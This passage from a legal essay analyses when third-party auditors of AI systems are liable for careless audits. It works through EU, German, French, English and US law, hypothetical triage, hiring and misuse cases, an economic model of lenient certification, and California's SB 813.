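Langenbucher attributes the split between Germany and France to the EU court's decision to leave liability to national law. But courts in both countries started from the same EU test, and since 2020 both have accepted that patients may have a claim. They also disagreed about the facts, particularly whether papers in front of TÜV's auditors should have made them suspicious. EU law has since required notified bodies to make unannounced visits to makers of medical devices.

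### Notified bodies under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act also uses notified bodies, but only for some of the systems it classes as high-risk. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains which assessment Article 43 requires for each type of system. For biometric systems such as remote face recognition, the developer must use a notified body unless it has fully applied official standards. For the other uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, the developer assesses its own system. AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, goes through the assessment those rules require, with the AI Act's requirements added.

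Emergency triage software is usually a medical device, and most software that guides treatment must be assessed by a notified body under the medical device rules. Annex III also lists emergency triage systems, which on its own would suggest self-assessment. The AI Act's duties for these systems are not yet in force. A July 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

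Winau and colleagues applied the 2020 German ruling to the draft AI Act. They reject a claim through the developer's contract for much the same reason as the court did, since the developer wants a certificate so that it can sell its system. They think a claim under section 823(2) is possible in principle, because the draft was meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights and gave notified bodies specific tasks to that end. One objection is that a biometric system can affect an unlimited number of people, but they answer that the draft allowed remote identification in public spaces only in exceptional cases. They also think the court's point about leniency may apply even more strongly to AI, because vague requirements leave the notified body a lot of room to favour its client. The claimant would still have to prove fault and causation, which could be very hard with a complex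 system.

The argument still works under the final Act, although some article numbers have changed. The notified body's duty to verify conformity has moved from Article 33(1) in the draft to Article 34(1), while the assessment procedures remain in Article 43 and Annex VII. The draft required training data to be "free of errors and complete", but Article 10(3) now requires this only "to the best extent possible", which makes it harder to prove that a notified body was wrong to approve a system.

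Article 31(9), which was Article 33(8) in the draft, requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability or does the assessment itself. Langenbucher thinks this insurance is more likely meant to cover claims by the developer than claims by injured people. The Act gives individuals no right to damages, and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets them claim from the maker of defective software but not from whoever certified it. A proposed directive on AI liability, withdrawn in October 2025, would not have covered certifiers either. If Langenbucher is right, a notified body's insurance may not cover damages that a patient wins against it under national law.

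### The injured patient

In the United States, section 311 fits the patient's case better than section 324A. The auditor supplied false information, the hospital acted on it by installing the system, and the auditor should have expected this to endanger emergency patients. The auditor might object that it gave the report to the developer, not the hospital, but this objection is weak if the auditor knew that hospitals were the intended readers. A stronger defence is that the hospital acted unreasonably in relying on the report. If so, the patient's claim under section 311 could fail because of the hospital's mistake.

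Section 324A is harder to satisfy. Condition (c) requires reliance by the developer or the patient, so the hospital's reliance does not count. The patient would have to show that the developer relied on the audit, perhaps by skipping its own tests. A developer that knew its test cases were also training cases can hardly have been misled by the result. Condition (b) requires the auditor to have taken over the developer's duty to test the product, but auditors usually check a developer's testing without replacing it. Condition (a) depends on what would have happened without the audit. If the hospital would not have bought the system, the careless report arguably increased the risk to its patients.

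In England the patient would rely on *Perrett*. The auditor would reply that the aircraft inspector could ground the aircraft, whereas a hospital can buy software without a voluntary audit. That reply is weaker if the hospital made a clean audit a condition of buying. A notice that the report is for the client alone would not defeat the claim, because under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 a business cannot exclude liability for injuries caused by its negligence.

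In Germany and France the outcome could depend on what the auditor had in its files. If the developer had given the auditor a list of training cases that included the 1,000 test cases, the patient could compare this to PIP's missing gel purchases. In France the hospital and the insurer could make the same argument, since distributors sued TÜV alongside patients. If the developer had hidden the overlap, the auditor would have a defence like the one that worked for TÜV in Germany. A German claim under section 823(2) would also require a breach of a protective law, and a private auditor not acting as a notified body has no duties under Article 34. The patient would instead have to argue under section 823(1) that the auditor breached a general duty to protect others from injury.

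### A job applicant rejected by a tool certified as unbiased

Suppose an auditor carelessly certifies a hiring tool as unbiased, and the tool rejects a qualified woman because of her sex. She has lost a chance at a job but has suffered no physical harm, so she cannot recover under sections 311 and 324A. She probably cannot recover under section 552 either, because only the employer relied on the certificate. In the United States, her realistic claim is for discrimination, against the employer or possibly the tool's vendor.

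English law offers the applicant a possible analogy. In *Spring v. Guardian Assurance* (1994), the House of Lords held that a former employer owed a duty to the subject of a careless job reference, although only the prospective employer relied on it. A court would have to extend *Spring* considerably to cover the applicant, because a reference is about one named person whom its author knows, and the auditor assessed a tool and had never heard of her.

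In Germany, section 823(2) can cover financial loss if the breached law was meant to prevent it. Winau and colleagues read the draft AI Act as protecting fundamental rights as well as health. For hiring tools, however, the Act relies on self-assessment, so there is usually no notified body to sue. Langenbucher notes that legal commentators think a developer may still choose to use a notified body, while Jacobs and colleagues read Article 43 as requiring the internal procedure. If a notified body did certify a hiring tool voluntarily, a court would have to decide whether the Act's duties for notified bodies applied.

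France may be the most promising place for her to sue, because French courts compensate financial loss caused by fault and can award damages for a lost chance. She would still have to prove that a careful audit would have revealed the bias and that the employer would then have stopped using the tool.

### A bystander harmed through misuse of a general-purpose model

Suppose an auditor reviews the safety practices of a company that makes a general-purpose AI model and carelessly reports that the model's safeguards reliably block requests for help building weapons. Someone then uses the model to build a bomb, which injures a passer-by. The injury is physical, so the American rules can apply, but its connection to the audit is much weaker than in the patient's case.

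Under section 311, the passer-by would have to show that someone other than the bomber relied on the audit report, most plausibly the developer when it decided to release the model. The same evidence could satisfy condition (c) of section 324A. If the developer had already released the model, or would have done so whatever the auditor found, both arguments fail. The passer-by must also prove that the model made a difference, since the bomber might have found the same instructions elsewhere.

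In American law, a deliberate crime often breaks the chain of causation, but not necessarily when the crime is the danger the defendant was supposed to guard against. An auditor hired to test safeguards against weapon-building therefore could not escape liability merely because someone else committed the crime. An auditor hired only to check whether the company followed its own safety policy has a better defence, because it never undertook to find out whether the safeguards worked. Under the Illinois Act, an auditor could also argue that its work concerned catastrophic risk, not an attack on one person.

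The auditor would also cite *N.N.V.*, since experts still disagree about how to test such safeguards, while the passer-by would cite *Snyder*. *Snyder* is more persuasive if the auditor skipped a test that it said it had run, because that mistake does not involve scientific disagreement. In the EU, the passer-by could not rely on a notified body's duties under the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, but it uses notified bodies only for high-risk systems.

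## What counts as a careless AI audit, and how far liability should reach

An auditor that owes a duty of care is liable only if its work fell below that of a reasonably competent auditor. Accountants have detailed professional rules on what competent work involves, but AI auditors have few, so a court would have to work out the standard of care from common practice, published standards, the terms of the job and the access the auditor had.

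### Finding the standard of care

Courts learn about common practice from expert witnesses. In England, professionals are usually not careless if they followed a practice that a responsible body of their colleagues accepts, unless the practice fails logical scrutiny. American courts also defer to established professions, but following custom isn't always a defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two barges sank in a storm while towed by tugs that had no working radios to receive the forecast. A federal appeal court held the tug owners liable even though radios were not yet standard equipment. Similarly, some auditors of hiring tools have used randomly generated scores, and a court could find that careless even if many auditors did it.

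Published standards give limited help in defining a careless AI audit. Langenbucher describes ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations govern AI, including oversight roles and risk management. Such a standard gives a tester little guidance on how many emergency cases to use or where to get them. She also points out that accountants agree on what terms such as "going concern" mean, while AI researchers still disagree about "fairness" and "explainability".

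California has started to fill this gap. From January 2029, auditors must register with the state before they assess the controls a company needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). They must follow widely recognised industry standards suited to the system, where these exist. They must also file an operating procedure that names the standards they apply and gives the basis for any claims about how reliable their methods are. A claimant could compare this procedure with what the auditor did.

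If an auditor breaks these rules, the state can remove it from the registry and refer it to the Attorney General. The law neither gives injured people a right to sue nor protects auditors from ordinary negligence claims. The triage audit would probably fall outside the law because the developer commissioned an accuracy test, not a check on legal compliance. A court could still treat the law as evidence of good practice.

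Whether an auditor was careless depends partly on what it was hired to do, so one hired to measure bias isn't careless for failing to test security. The triage auditor can't use that defense, because its report was about how often the system missed emergencies.

Limited access excuses an auditor from some tests, but not from disclosing that it didn't run them. An auditor with "black-box" access can only send the system inputs and look at its outputs, while one with "white-box" access can also examine the model's internal workings and training data. A triage auditor with black-box access could not have compared the test cases with the training data. But it could have asked the developer where the cases came from, obtained fresh ones from a hospital, or written in the report that it couldn't make this comparison. AB 1405 requires registered auditors to describe any material gaps in their evidence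 or access.

Auditors have reasons to keep quiet about such gaps. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that independent evaluators depend on the leading AI companies to grant access voluntarily, which gives them a strong incentive not to upset those companies. Former employees of these companies founded many of the evaluation groups and make up most of their staff, and some probably still hold shares. He concludes that injured people may struggle to find experts willing to testify against a developer. The problem could be worse in a suit against an auditor, because the witness would be criticising a colleague in a very small field.

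Ramakrishnan would let a claimant suing a developer reach the jury by showing that the model clearly malfunctioned, without further proof of carelessness. That rule would be hard to extend to auditors, because a system can malfunction even after a careful audit.

### When a careful audit gets the wrong answer

If the triage auditor had tested 1,000 fresh cases, it would still have had about a 37% chance of finding no misses. A report of that result would have been accurate, and the auditor would not have been careless just because the system later injured someone.

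The auditor could still have been careless in wording its report. Even if the system missed none of the 1,000 test cases, its true miss rate could be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. Writing "the system does not miss emergencies" would therefore claim more than any test of that size can support. Stating the limit would have told the hospital what the test could and could not detect.

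### Proving that a careful audit would have made a difference

The outcome of a case can depend on how many cases a careful auditor would have tested. Suppose the court finds that competent auditors use 500 fresh cases. A system that misses one emergency in 1,000 has only about a 39% chance of missing at least one in 500 (1 minus 0.999 to the power of 500). A careful audit would probably have found no misses and given the hospital the same clean result. A claimant who must prove causation on the balance of probabilities would therefore lose, even though the auditor was careless. The chance of finding a miss exceeds 50% only when the test includes at least 693 cases.

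This gives the auditor a reason to argue that competent auditors run small tests. The hospital could reply that the auditor promised 1,000 cases in its report, so the test should be compared with one on 1,000 fresh cases, which would have a 63% chance of revealing a miss. It could also accept the smaller number and argue that a careful auditor reporting on 500 cases would have disclosed a possible miss rate of up to about 6 in 1,000, which would have deterred the hospital. Or it could avoid the arithmetic by relying on the auditor's failure to disclose where the cases came from.

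Even a 63% chance that the audit would have found a miss may not be enough if it is doubtful that the hospital would then have walked away. If there is a 70% chance that one reported miss would have stopped the purchase, the chance of both is only 44%. Courts seldom multiply probabilities like this, but the auditor's lawyers can make the same argument without numbers.

Some courts compensate for a lost chance instead of requiring a more than 50% probability that the negligence caused the loss. On this basis, a French court could award the hospital about $790,000, or 39% of its $2 million loss. The House of Lords rejected this approach for a physical injury in *Hotson v East Berkshire* (1987), where a boy had lost a 25% chance of avoiding a permanent disability. Some American states allow such claims, mainly in medical malpractice cases.

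### The economic case for liability

Germany's Federal Court of Justice recognised in its 2020 PIP ruling that an assessor has a reason to approve its clients' products if only those clients can sue it. Winau and colleagues add that competition makes this worse. In their model, some assessors examine products carefully and others hand out "courtesy certificates" without a proper check. Clients and users can't tell them apart. Competition pushes fees down to cost, and careful assessors go out of business because their work costs more. Users then learn nothing from a certificate. If 80% of all products comply with the rules, for example, so do 80% of certified products.

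Liability changes the calculation. Winau and colleagues give the assessor's profit per certificate as:

c + (b − k)y − (1 − y)(1 − α)(h + s)ϑ

Here c is the fee and k is the cost of a careful examination. The value of y is 1 if the assessor does that examination and 0 if not, and b is how much the assessor values doing its duty. The share of clients whose products comply is α, so 1 − α is the share whose products don't. The assessor may have to pay damages (h) and a fine (s) for certifying a product that doesn't comply. Winau and colleagues define ϑ as the probability of a "notification", which in context means the chance that a wrong certificate comes to light and leads to a claim or fine.

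Suppose the fee is $100,000, 20% of clients are non-compliant, ϑ is 0.05 and there are no fines. The expected liability on each courtesy certificate is then 1% of the damages (0.2 × 0.05), so a careless assessor breaks even when damages are $10 million. If damages are $5 million, its expected liability is $50,000 and it still makes $50,000 per certificate. If they are $20 million, its expected liability is $200,000 and it loses $100,000 per certificate.

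Careful assessors could win customers before damages reach that level. If a careful examination costs $60,000, an assessor facing $5 million in damages can undercut careful rivals by charging just over $50,000 for a courtesy certificate. Once damages exceed $6 million, issuing the courtesy certificate costs more than doing the careful examination.

The result depends heavily on two assumptions that may not hold for AI audits. The first is that wrong certificates come to light. Winau and colleagues acknowledge that liability claims can help expose them only if the people affected can recognise that a system doesn't comply, and a rejected job applicant usually can't. If ϑ fell to 0.025, the break-even point would double to $20 million. The second assumption is that the assessor can pay. A small firm with $3 million and no insurance can't lose more than that, so its expected liability per certificate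 never exceeds $30,000, whatever a court awards.

### The case against strict liability

In the model, a careful assessor pays nothing, which is roughly how negligence works. Under strict liability, an auditor would have to pay whenever a system it had approved turned out to be faulty, however careful the audit. Suppose a careful audit misses the fault in 37% of non-compliant systems, as a test of 1,000 fresh cases would in the triage example. With damages of $20 million, a careful auditor would then face an expected liability of about $74,000 per certificate and would have to pass it on to its clients, including the honest ones.

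Langenbucher shares much of Winau and colleagues' concern about lenient auditors. New firms have no reputation to lose and may compete by being easy to please, while established firms may hesitate to criticise clients that also buy their consulting services. But she rejects strict liability as the remedy, for four reasons:

- AI laws use vague terms, so nobody can predict which claims will succeed, and this makes both litigation and insurance expensive.
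- Auditors often see only part of the system, so they are not the party best placed to prevent harm.
- The public reads a certificate as approval of the whole product, even if the auditor checked only one aspect of it.
- Auditors who fear lawsuits may test too much and recommend precautions that aren't worth their cost.

The second and third reasons are much weaker as objections to a negligence standard, because a court applying that standard considers what the auditor agreed to check and what it had access to. The first and fourth apply to negligence too. An auditor that can't tell what a court will regard as careful has a strong incentive to be overcautious.

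The two sides therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Winau and colleagues defend claims that require proof of fault, while Langenbucher argues against liability without fault, which she says people have rarely proposed for AI auditors. They still disagree about how much to rely on lawsuits. Langenbucher would rely mainly on rules that apply before anything goes wrong, and recent history partly supports her. After the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard, neither the United States nor Germany made auditors strictly liable to investors. The United States created a new audit regulator, and Germany raised the caps on what auditors owe their own clients, removing them for gross negligence.

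Her own proposals cover disclosure and governance. Auditors would publish their testing methods in general terms and give each client's result as a short certificate or score, which would protect the client's secrets. She concedes that this disclosure could make an auditor's methods less valuable commercially and fix standards too early. Auditors would also need accreditation and independence from their clients, on the model of the EU's notified bodies, and clients would set up something like a board audit committee with enough technical knowledge to deal with the auditors.

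Accreditation alone gives limited protection against careless audits, since TÜV Rheinland was a notified body throughout the years it failed to notice PIP's fraud. Disclosure looks more promising, partly because it would make lawsuits more effective. Published methods would give courts a standard to apply and make careless audits easier to detect, which corresponds to a higher ϑ in Winau and colleagues' model.

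Langenbucher quotes Cardozo's warning in *Ultramares* about indeterminate liability as one of the standard objections to holding financial auditors strictly liable. Ramakrishnan cites the same case in discussing whether AI developers should pay for financial losses when their models deceive people.

### Caps, insurance and pressure to hire auditors

A cap on damages would make an auditor's liability easier to insure. Langenbucher notes that some supporters of strict liability for financial gatekeepers, including the law professor Frank Partnoy, have accepted caps in exchange. But a low cap can remove the incentive to be careful. With the invented figures above, a cap of ten times the fee, or $1 million, would reduce the expected liability for a courtesy certificate to $10,000.

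Compulsory insurance, which the EU's AI Act requires of most notified bodies, makes an injured person with a valid claim more likely to be paid. It encourages care only if insurers charge careless auditors more. To do that, insurers would have to inspect auditors' work or build up a record of past claims, and little such record exists for AI auditing.

Ramakrishnan suggests using liability to make developers hire auditors. Legislatures could make a developer that wrongfully injures someone pay extra damages if it had not hired competent, credibly independent third parties to investigate that kind of risk. After a catastrophe, its officers and directors could be personally liable. He doubts changes to liability rules will be enough, partly because fear of being sued discourages developers from looking for risks. He therefore wants the law to give independent parties the power to check developers'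 safety work.

Extra damages of this kind would increase demand for audits, but some developers would look for the cheapest audit that satisfied the rule. Courts would have to decide whether the auditor had been competent and independent, much as they do when someone sues the auditor.

### California's SB 813

California began with the opposite idea, protecting developers from lawsuits if they passed an audit. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March 2025 version of the bill would have had the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Certification at the time of an injury would have been a defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except those alleging intentional misconduct. As the committee summarised it, the defence was not limited to developers, so a certifier might have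 tried to defeat a claim against it by relying on the certificate it had issued.

The committee warned in its analysis that immunity discourages care and leaves injured people to bear losses they did not cause. It also noted that Fathom, the organisation sponsoring the bill, thought only a handful of bodies, including itself, were qualified to become certifiers.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the bill's next version weakened the protection by replacing the defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care. A claimant could have overcome the presumption with evidence. That version stalled in committee in May 2025, according to BillTrack50.

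An amendment of January 5, 2026 introduced a state commission and "independent verification organizations" (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 813*, 2026), and the presumption disappeared. By June the commission was to write two sets of standards, one for legal compliance and one for best practice (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2026). Courts could have measured an audit against either set. The final bill dropped the commission, and the state will instead draw on existing standards when it decides which auditors qualify.

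The governor signed the bill on September 9, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027 and is voluntary, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set the criteria for verification organisations. The agency must consider their expertise and independence, and the organisations may not accept payment that depends on their findings. The agency must also set up procedures for suspending them that take account of misrepresentations in audit reports and failures to follow appropriate standards.

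The Act does not specify when an auditor is liable to third parties, and gives them no immunity from such liability. It does not create liability "solely for failure to comply with a standard", but a claimant could cite such a failure as evidence of carelessness. If a defendant is sued over harm from developing, modifying or using AI, an audit that followed one of the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. That provision concerns developers and deployers, so auditors remain subject to ordinary negligence law.

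The 2025 version would have made the auditor's liability matter much more. In the invented case, the patient can't recover from the developer because it is insolvent. With a defence based on certification, patients injured by a certified system would have been unable to recover even from a developer that could pay. The certifier might have been the only party left to sue apart from the hospital, and if the certifier owed no duty or had no money, the patient could have recovered nothing.

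Immunity would also have made certificates more valuable, so developers would probably have paid more for them. If the fee in the earlier calculation rose to $300,000, damages would have to reach $30 million before courtesy certificates stopped being profitable.

Under the enacted law, a developer can be liable despite a clean audit, but the audit may help its defence. A patient suing a solvent developer would therefore have good reason to show that the audit was careless, and could use the same evidence against the auditor.
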